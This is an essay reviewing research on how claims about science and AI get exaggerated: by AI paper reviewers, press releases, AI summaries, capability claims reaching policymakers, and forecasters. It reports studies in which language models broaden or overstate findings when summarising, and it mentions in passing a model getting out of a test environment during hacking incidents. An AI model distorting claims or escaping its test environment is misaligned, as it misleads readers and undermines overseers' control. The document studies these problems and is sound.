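A newer experiment uses machine learning papers, but its readers are models rather than people. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each paper in two styles, one more confident and one more hedged, with instructions to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim unchanged. Six other models then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10.

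| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher | Average scores (confident, hedged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6, 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6, 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7, 4.5 |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2, 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0, 7.7 |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1, 5.3 |

In the remaining cases the two versions scored the same. All six models gave the confident version higher scores on average, by between 0.1 and 0.8 points. Differences this small can still change a decision. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version for 2.8%. Its scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, so agreement with people doesn't rule out this bias.

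Some decisions would change anyway, because a model can score the same paper differently on different runs. The researchers also compared rewrites in the styles of native and non-native English writers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted only the native version for 7.5% of papers and only the non-native version for 8.5%, roughly what chance alone would produce. None of the six models showed a significant preference for either style.

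Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric", but their results suggest that the models mostly penalise hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8, and the hedged versions had 13.6, about nine times the original rate. All six models scored the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a further test with three of the models, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores for all three. Removing boosters, the words that express certainty, significantly changed scores only for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

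Heavy hedging probably also changes the content. The researchers illustrate the method with a passage from their own introduction, which describes a framework that changes a paper's style "while preserving" its content. The hedged version changes this to "while seeking to preserve", which drops the claim that the framework succeeds. A reviewer could reasonably give a lower score to a method whose authors seem unsure that it works.

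These results seem to conflict with those of Liao and colleagues, whose AI reviewers gave higher scores to text with many added qualifications. The two studies probably tested different kinds of caution. In Liao and colleagues' study, GPT-6-astra wrote the qualifications to withstand peer review, so many of them may have answered objections a reviewer would raise. Claude Opus 5 had instructions to sound less certain without narrowing any claim. An AI reviewer may give higher scores for specific limits, such as "we tested only English text", but lower scores for general hedging, such as "our method appears to help".

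### What this means for machine learning papers

All the trials with human readers used texts about health. No randomised trial appears to have tested whether wording changes how people judge machine learning papers, and the medical results may not carry over. Medical trials usually name a main measure in advance, so an attentive reader can notice when an abstract leaves it out. Machine learning papers often report many benchmarks without naming a main one, which could make an omitted result harder to notice. But machine learning researchers can sometimes run the code themselves, and many follow the same benchmarks closely enough to recognise a selective comparison.

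The medical trials give more reason to worry about missing or obscured results than about adjectives, but no trial has compared the two directly, and the tests of praise were too small to rule out a modest effect. For the near-duplicate filter, the phrase "remarkable gains" would probably have little effect on the judgement of an expert who can see all three scores, while leaving out the third benchmark could mislead even a careful reader.

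## What press releases, news stories and AI summaries do to a claim

Most people who hear about a research finding never read its abstract. They get a version rewritten by a press officer, a journalist or an AI model, which can leave out the conditions under which the result held, what it was compared with, or the authors' uncertainty. In health research, most exaggerated news stories follow a press release that already exaggerates. AI summaries often broaden claims too, but this varies a great deal between models.

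### One finding, rewritten three times

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI-written summaries of scientific texts with the originals. In one test, LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarized 100 medical abstracts after being told not to introduce any inaccuracies. Ninety-three of its summaries contained a broad conclusion, such as one about patients in general rather than the patients in the study. Only 20 of the original abstracts did, so the model had broadened 73 of them.

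Utrecht University's press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, states that chatbots "produce inaccurate conclusions" in "up to 73 per cent of the cases". "Up to" shows that this was the worst result, but not that it came from one model, one prompt and 100 medical abstracts. The release also changes the comparison, because Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether a summary was broader than its source, not whether it was wrong. "The treatment is effective" may be true even if the paper said only that the treatment "was effective". Scimex's release about the same paper, *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, is more accurate on this point because it uses "overgeneralise".

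The headline of Live Science's story, *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, adds that "the newest models are especially guilty". Peters and Chin-Yee did find that newer models tended to do worse, but they noted that ChatGPT-4.5, the most recent model they tested, was an exception. The Utrecht release had already left out that exception. However, the story also restored some uncertainty that the release lacked. One outside expert suggested testing texts in other languages, and another thought a deeper analysis of prompts might have clarified the results.

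An AI summary of the paper could go wrong in other ways. Suppose a chatbot wrote, "Chatbots exaggerate scientific findings, so researchers should not use them for summaries." This omits that only six of the ten models produced summaries that were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain broad conclusions. It also presents a past result as a general truth and adds advice that the paper doesn't give. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest using Claude, whose summaries were closest to the originals.

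One exaggeration originated in the paper itself. Peters and Chin-Yee write that AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations, and both releases repeat the figure. It comes from an odds ratio of 4.85, which compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, that ratio would put the AI figure at about 68%, a little over twice as high. The paper also describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain a broad conclusion. This is impossible because 20% of the medical abstracts already contained one, so the rate for summaries could be at most five times as high.

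### Exaggeration in health press releases

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) investigated where exaggeration in the news comes from. The study compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and 668 related news stories, with the original journal articles.

They looked for three kinds of exaggeration. The first was advice more direct than the article's, rated on a four-level scale from no advice to explicit advice for the public. The second was a causal claim, based on correlational data, that was stronger than the article's. They rated these claims on a seven-point scale, where saying wine is "linked to" cancer risk ranks below saying it "might increase" the risk, and saying it "increases" the risk ranks highest. The third was a conclusion about humans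 that went beyond the article's when the research was on animals, cells or computer simulations.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Broader conclusion about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Applying these rates to the number of stories in each group suggests that about 70% of stories with exaggerated causal claims followed an exaggerated release. The share is higher for the other two kinds of exaggeration. Journalists also added their own exaggeration, but much less often.

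These figures are correlations, and some findings may simply be easier for both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. But journalists work from press releases, so at least part of the link is probably causal. The rates for press releases are harder to interpret. They use the journal article as the baseline, so they leave out any overclaim in the article itself. But they include changes that readers may not notice, such as the step from "linked to" to "might increase". Several of the same researchers later put these two phrases in one category, based on research into which causal phrases readers distinguish.

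Press releases that exaggerated were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for causal claims, and 50% and 43% for conclusions about humans. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit. For advice, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 21. Qiu and colleagues found that boldly framed machine learning papers got more attention online, but that finding is also correlational.

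### A trial of altered press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news. Nine UK press offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned the releases to four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the main claims to the evidence, with "may" or "linked" for correlational studies and direct causal wording for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a statement about whether the study could establish cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a harmless synonym change. The press offices could refuse the suggestions.

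The trial found little effect. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had intended to correct the release's claims, and in 52% when they hadn't. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences for main claims (62% and 60%) and for statements about causality (15% and 10%) were not. Headlines for releases assigned only the correction of claims matched the evidence no more often than those for the control group.

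The trial was a weak test because most of the releases were already careful. Among the 144 releases assigned to have their claims corrected, the researchers suggested changing only 22 headlines, and the press offices agreed to nine. Even before any suggestions, the drafts were more cautious than releases from 2014 and 2015. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports fewer causal overstatements after the 2014 study appeared. That study may have prompted the improvement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

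Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final content. This comparison shows larger differences but loses the benefit of randomisation. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% of the time when it didn't. Explicit statements about causality, most of them caveats, appeared in 20% of news items when the release contained one and in under 1% otherwise. News items therefore seem to include a caveat almost only when the release does, and most omit it even then.

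The trial found no sign that caution in press releases reduces news coverage. About 55% of releases led to news whether or not the researchers had tried to correct the claims. Releases that contained a statement about causality were covered more often than the rest (66% compared with 52%), though this comparison wasn't randomised.

### How AI models broaden research findings

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science and psychology journals. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. They classed a text as broad if its conclusions described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action.

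In one of their examples, the original abstract concluded that two weekly doses of a drug, dulaglutide, were better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in such patients, omitting the doses, the time limit and the comparison with placebo. Other changes were much milder, such as from saying that coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats to saying that it "does not significantly increase" them.

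The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts. The share among the original abstracts was 20%.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an effect like the one where people told not to think of a pink elephant keep thinking of it, but they didn't test this. Another possible cause is length, which the analysis doesn't adjust for. One broad sentence was enough to class a whole summary as broad, so a prompt that led to longer summaries would raise the count.

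The claim that newer models did worse also depends heavily on LLaMA 3.3. With a plain request, the six newer models exceeded the original abstracts by an average of 32 percentage points, compared with about 19 for the four older ones. Without LLaMA 3.3, the newer models' average falls to about 25. The researchers also used chat websites for most of the newer models and an API for most tests of the older ones, which may explain part of the difference.

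The results may not carry over to machine learning papers. Of the 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals, 88 already contained a broad conclusion, and 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them did. For the medical abstracts, the number rose from 20 to 50. Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, which gives a model more room to broaden them. Machine learning abstracts often use the present tense ("our method outperforms the baseline"), so this test would probably show little change even if a summary dropped important limits.

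A model may also overstate a result because it had no access to the full paper. Thelwall points out that paywalls and copyright can limit a model to the abstract, where the main claim is often stronger than in the discussion section. Another possible cause is that models treat sweeping statements as more credible than people do. *Generics in science communication*, a later study, found that language models rated such statements higher than both laypeople and experts did.

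### Tests of newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested more recent models, but measured changes in certainty rather than scope. They gave the models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them to rewrite each as if reporting it in *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version expressed more certainty.

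| Model | More certain than the original | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Belem and colleagues conclude that most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. Claude and Gemini did so here, but GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. These results therefore don't support the general claim that AI models exaggerate, although all three models often changed the original level of certainty. Journalists' sentences about the same findings differed from the original in certainty only 24% of the time by the same measure, but this comparison is loose because the journalists were doing a different task.

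These percentages depend on judging which of two sentences is more certain, which people also find difficult. Human annotators agreed only weakly (a score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4-mini matched the annotators' average view somewhat better than a typical annotator did, so its ratings are reasonable evidence of overall patterns but not of the certainty of individual sentences.

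Instructions worked better in this study. Across five smaller models, telling the model to keep the meaning, not to hallucinate and to preserve the level of certainty reduced the share of altered news rewrites from 64% to 42%. The instruction about certainty also made increases in certainty about as rare as decreases. A specific request may work better than a general request to avoid inaccuracies, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Their results also differ on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The lowest setting reduced overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's study but increased changes in certainty in Belem and colleagues' study, so lowering the temperature isn't a dependable remedy.

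Other recent studies are more favourable to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no distortions or hallucinations in 75 answers to questions about cancer papers, though with that sample size the true error rate could still be as high as about 4%. But the models left out a good deal of information. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, a small exploratory study, found that AI summaries were comparable to human ones in errors. Neither study shows that models preserve the scope of a claim, but both suggest that invented facts are a smaller problem than the omission of a claim's limits.

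### Is news coverage of AI uncritical?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an essay for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, Nielsen argues that industry often leads coverage of AI and that reporters often take its claims at face value. In the institute's 2018 study of UK news, nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen also cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices and a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage. Most of this research predates the boom in generative AI.

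A company can announce a product in a blog post or at a launch event without publishing a peer-reviewed paper. Reporters may then have no methods section to consult, and researchers can't check the announcement against a journal article as Sumner and colleagues did. A reporter can partly make up for the missing paper by contacting an independent expert.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found more caution in 208 articles about AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles used grandiose language, and more described AI as falling short of earlier promises. Where hype appeared, it was often confined to one or two sentences connected to people from the industry.

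The tone differed sharply with the choice of sources. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 46% of those that also cited others, and 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. Some of this gap may reflect the subject, since a reporter covering a product launch is more likely to interview developers than one covering surveillance. Even among the articles that cited only people with a stake, costs dominated in 21%, because the journalists added their own criticism.

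The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examined newspapers in the US, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. It found their coverage of AI more nuanced and critical than previously assumed.

These findings can all be true, because leading newspapers may be more critical than the news as a whole. But the studies mostly measure tone and sources, which are poor guides to accuracy, since a positive article can be correct and a cautious one can claim too little. Vicsek and colleagues studied articles published up to five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and some argued that expectations should come down.

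### Advice for researchers who speak to reporters

In *NLP Meets the World*, Wilson (2025) advises researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The advice covers unrealistic expectations, ethical failures and words that suggest human thought.

Wilson recommends explaining what words such as "predict" and "reason" mean in context, or replacing them with words that don't suggest thinking. Researchers should also describe the benchmark behind a claim. The team that built the near-duplicate filter, for instance, could tell a reporter that a classifier with the filter sorted slightly more texts correctly on two English tests and fewer on a third, but shouldn't say that the filter helps a classifier "understand" text. Such descriptions may also work better than a list of scores. Wilson cites an observation that performance figures put off general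 audiences. If a reporter uses a human metaphor, Wilson suggests acknowledging that it comes naturally and then explaining where it fails.

To keep expectations realistic, Wilson suggests talking about successes that people now take for granted, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, and showing how long research can take to become useful, such as the decades between the 1966 chatbot Eliza and modern virtual assistants. However, slow progress in the past is weak evidence about how fast current systems will improve.

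When a reporter asks about a harmful or unethical project, Wilson advises explaining what the researchers should have done differently, or why they should never have attempted it. One example is an experiment in which researchers secretly used a chatbot to try to persuade people on a Reddit forum. Wilson doesn't test any of this advice, and concedes that one careful researcher is unlikely to change how the public sees the field.

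## Capability claims that reached policymakers

In 2023, three claims about language models entered policy debates: that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, that it showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that models suddenly gain new abilities as they get larger. The claims, or the papers that made them, appear in an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures and in a UK government paper for an international summit. Critics objected to how researchers had framed each claim, but most of the underlying results held up. There is little evidence that any of the claims changed what a government did.

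### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The bar exam qualifies law graduates to practise in the US. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced on its website that the model had passed a simulated version "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Its technical report dropped the word "around" and put the score "in the top 10%". The researchers who ran the simulation wrote more cautiously in a footnote that the score was "approaching the 90th percentile". The ABA Journal reported the result to lawyers under the headline *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

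OpenAI cited no source for the percentile, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart of scores from Illinois in February 2019. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they tend to score lower. The median in Illinois was about 264 points out of 400 in February and 282 in July. Martínez then compared GPT-4 with other groups:

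| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All July test takers | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 48th | 69th | 15th |

The figures for the last two groups are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. One of the paper's tables gives 45th instead of 48th.

GPT-4's score was about 298 in every comparison, so the "top 10%" claim depended mostly on the choice of comparison group. The claim that GPT-4 passed is much better supported. Martínez reproduced its multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but questioned how the researchers had graded the essays, which earned 140. The pass mark in Arizona was 273, so GPT-4 would have passed there even with 25 fewer points on its essays. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, would have scored below the 10th percentile on the chart the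 researchers used. Martínez calls the improvement impressive but doubts that the exam is a good test of legal work, since practising lawyers don't answer multiple-choice questions.

The correction spread slowly. Martínez posted a first version on 18 May 2023, two months after the launch, and the journal published it in March 2024. Live Science then reported it to the general public in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, and *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) brought it to lawyers in an article for the New York State Bar Association. By then the original figure had circulated for a year. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, so these percentiles don't describe current systems.

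### "Sparks of AGI" and the pause letter

*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), by Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, tests an early version of GPT-4 on a wide range of tasks and suggests that the model could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

This claim is harder to check than a percentile because AGI has no agreed definition. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) points out that OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". GPT-4 clearly fell short of OpenAI's standard, but under a loose enough definition almost any versatile model shows sparks of AGI.

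*Sparks* appeared on 22 March 2023, the same date as *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". A note to that sentence cites only *Sparks* and the OpenAI technical report that contains the "top 10%" claim. The letter's evidence of GPT-4's abilities therefore came from OpenAI and its largest investor. The letter went out eight weeks before Martínez's correction, and its online version still cites both papers without mentioning the correction.

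The letter makes a stronger claim than the paper by dropping "incomplete", but a weaker one by dropping "AGI" and saying "becoming". Its main argument concerns future systems that might "outnumber, outsmart" people, and a lower bar exam percentile would barely affect that. The signatories could also have tried GPT-4 themselves, since OpenAI had released it to subscribers a week earlier. The letter doesn't show how much the title *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* influenced anyone who signed.

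The UK government used evidence from *Sparks* without repeating the paper's headline claim. *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper for the November 2023 AI Safety Summit, illustrates progress by reprinting a piece of GPT-4's output from *Sparks* beside output from older models. The example there supports only the uncontroversial claim that GPT-4 wrote better text than its predecessors.

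*Sparks* never received a correction like Martínez's, because it had no single number for critics to recalculate. Thais cites it as an example of "pernicious" claims about reasoning, arguing that good benchmark scores may come from patterns in the training data. Later models have weakened the more sweeping versions of that objection. In 2023 the UK government wrote that AI agents "often get stuck in loops" and struggled with most tasks. By 2026, agents were writing whole research papers, though these were often unreliable.

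### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Its graphs show scores staying near chance as models grow and then rising steeply. If abilities appear without warning, a government can't know what the next model will be able to do.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a sum's ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 35% to 90%. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will see a sudden leap where counting correct digits would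 show steady improvement.

The pause letter used the phrase "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities" without a citation. The UK discussion paper is more careful. It reprints one of Wei and colleagues' figures with the caption that capabilities "may appear suddenly or unexpectedly" as computing power increases. The text beside the figure describes cases of sudden improvement but adds that "the interpretation of these examples is contested". The objection therefore reached an official document within about six months, although a reader who looked only at the figure would miss it.

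The UK government concluded that developers can predict average performance fairly well but can't reliably predict which specific abilities a model will gain. That conclusion also doesn't depend on sudden jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues' reply only partly answers it. A smoother measure helps forecasters who already know which ability to track, but the discussion paper notes that users often discover abilities that nobody had tested for. An all-or-nothing score can also be the right one in practice, since a bank transfer with one wrong digit is useless.

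Current models can easily do many of the tasks in the original graphs, such as adding three-digit numbers. The graphs were also an incomplete guide to what a model might do, because they mostly relate performance to the scale of training. The UK discussion paper lists several cheap ways to improve a model after training, including better prompts, tools and further training on specialised data.

### Whether the claims changed decisions

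All three cases show how claims reached policymakers, but a citation in a policy document isn't evidence that the claim influenced a decision. The pause letter specifically demanded a moratorium, and no government imposed one.

The UK summit had several other possible causes. People in Britain had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since about 2012, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had already strengthened doubts about the government's light-touch approach. The discussion paper can't have prompted the summit, because officials wrote it for a meeting the government had already called. According to *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, a UK government press release from the week before the summit, the paper was meant to inform the discussions there. The paper states that it doesn't represent government policy. The UK set up an institute to study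 the risks, but unlike the EU, it held back from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

Claims can also reach the top of a government without a paper behind them. In January 2025, at the launch of the Stargate data-centre project, SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, stood beside President Trump and told reporters that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender use the remark to introduce their argument that talk of AGI helps companies attract investment and public money while avoiding accountability. But the companies had already agreed on Stargate, so the remark isn't evidence of what persuaded anyone to back it.

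Thais gives an example closer to an actual decision. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania adopted a screening tool to identify children at risk of mistreatment and used it to choose which families to investigate. Two years later, the tool's reported performance was found to have been too high, and the tool was found to make substantially more errors about Black families than about white ones. But Thais doesn't show that officials would have rejected the tool if they had known the correct figures. Showing that would require records of their deliberations, or a comparison with similar counties that saw more accurate figures.

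### The 2026 dispute over AI mathematics

In September 2026, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, urged policymakers to distrust what companies announce. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington. Their MIT Technology Review article, *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype* (published in Japanese as *「超知能」近づく？*), describes a run of announcements that the press covered breathlessly (Gebru and Bender, 2026). Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos found software vulnerabilities better than most security experts, several companies disclosed hacking incidents involving their models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical breakthroughs.

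Gebru and Bender argue that these stories proved less impressive once specialists examined them. According to a Ukrainian summary of their article, InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), they report that security experts blamed the hacking mainly on OpenAI's failure to take basic precautions. They also report that mathematicians impressed by OpenAI's press release later found the results less novel than they had seemed, and that some accused the company of plagiarism.

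The best-known of these results concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Live Science (*Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

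Proof-checking software has verified that each step of the proof follows from the ones before, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI or its press release to know that the proof is correct. But the check can't establish where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

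The answer matters for credit and for judging how original the agents' work was. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out an approach that other people had found, which would make the achievement smaller but still considerable. That wouldn't show that AI has little to offer mathematics, because the rival team also used AI heavily. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes the AI-assisted proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released two months later, which needs no outside force.

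Gebru and Bender argue more convincingly that success in mathematics and programming is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check automatically, such as drafting a law. These subjects suit AI companies because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to tune a model. Their explanation of the hacking incidents is less convincing as a reason to doubt the models. Careless security may well explain why a model could get out of a test environment, but the model still had to be capable of breaking into something.

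In a joint statement, hundreds of mathematicians warned that the industry has a commercial incentive to exaggerate, and urged policymakers to consult specialists instead of relying on press releases. That is good advice. In the Navier–Stokes case, it would have led an official to accept the theorem and keep an open mind about who deserved credit for it, whereas an official who discounted everything OpenAI announced would have been wrong about the theorem.

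### What policymakers should do about hype

Thais thinks the main danger is that officials will overestimate what AI can do, which may lead them to approve harmful systems or direct money to the wrong problems. To make claims more accurate, Thais proposes independent audits, compulsory documentation for public-sector systems, better technical education, and the use of existing consumer protection and fraud law against false claims. Audits would help only if auditors first checked whether a system works at all, without taking the developer's word for it.

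Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, reject this focus on accuracy. They argue that hype is a problem because it concentrates money and power in the AI industry, spreads AI quickly through other sectors and leaves the public with little say. In their view, teaching people to spot false claims would not fix this. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of those who promote AI and building movements that can push for alternatives.

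The Navier–Stokes proof shows why they have a point, since a true claim can attract investment and political favour just as well as a false one. But their approach is incomplete, because a government that wants to limit the industry's power still needs to know what AI systems can do before it can decide which jobs, weapons or public services they will affect. Movements that contest hype also lose credibility if they deny abilities that people can see for themselves.

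Critics of technology companies' power can still value technical accuracy. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026), Thais argues that these companies benefit from public confusion and fear, which distract from present harms, but still recommends technical literacy alongside regulation and democratic input. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru similarly accuses the companies' leaders of marketing their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves. Both want existing laws to apply.

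Governments that learn to discount bold claims, however, may be unprepared when one turns out to be true. The UK discussion paper warned in 2023 that capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and had arrived faster than expected. Critics of hype can also be out of date, as Bowman found with papers that judged new models by old ones. Thais wrote in 2024 that "only a handful of prototype vehicles" had driven themselves on public roads. That would have badly misinformed a transport official, because Waymo was already selling driverless taxi rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

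Policymakers cannot reliably judge a capability claim by its tone. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on AI education, observes that people with real experience of what AI can do may describe it in ways that are "formally identical to hype", with urgent warnings and dramatic historical comparisons. Officials who dismiss everyone who sounds excited will therefore miss what some of the best-informed people are telling them.

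Governments can avoid much of this guesswork by testing models or commissioning their own reviews of the evidence. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology. At the 2023 summit, 30 countries agreed to support an independent scientific report, which the UK government published in 2025. Neither governments nor companies influenced its content. Such work takes longer to produce than a press release, and testers can miss abilities that users discover later. But it would have caught a mistake like the bar exam percentile, which one researcher corrected using public exam statistics.

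## How forecasters respond to claims of progress

A claim of rapid progress should change a forecast only to the extent that people would be less likely to make it if progress were slow. Stock phrases therefore justify almost no change, while a surprising test result can justify a large one. In late 2024, one such result happened to come out while several hundred forecasters were submitting their answers. Those who answered after it gave much higher and more accurate forecasts, even though the number they relied on was probably too high.

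### A stock phrase and a surprising result

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A forecaster turns the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and turns the answer back into a probability:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 30% chance to AI progress being fast, or odds of 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, and then reads a paper that opens with a remark about rapid progress. If 95% of papers open with such a remark when progress is fast and 90% when it is slow, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The odds rise to 0.45 and the probability to 31%.

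Suppose the forecaster instead sees a benchmark result that had an 80% chance of appearing by now if progress is fast, but only a 10% chance if it is slow. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises the probability of fast progress from 30% to 77%.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of fast progress, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One paper with the stock phrase | 1.06 | 31% |
| One paper without it | 0.5 | 18% |
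| One surprising result | 8 | 77% |
| Ten stock phrases, wrongly counted as independent | 1.72 | 42% |

The 42% comes from raising the ratio for one phrase to the tenth power. If researchers copied the phrase from one another, the ten copies provide about as much evidence as one, and the forecaster should stay at 31%. Even if the papers were independent, finding the phrase in only nine of the ten would lower the probability to 26%, because the one paper without it lowers the probability more than the other nine raise it.

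Repeated reports of the same result distort a forecast more when the result is strong evidence. A forecaster who treated ten news stories about the surprising result as ten separate results would multiply the odds that progress is fast by more than a billion and become practically certain of it.

Exaggeration weakens evidence too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the researchers would have reported the surprising result whether or not it was real. The probability that they report it is then 84% if progress is fast and 28% if it is slow. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 8 to 3, so the forecaster should end with a 56% probability of fast progress instead of 77%. Forecasters therefore need to know how often such claims hold up, as well as what they would mean if true.

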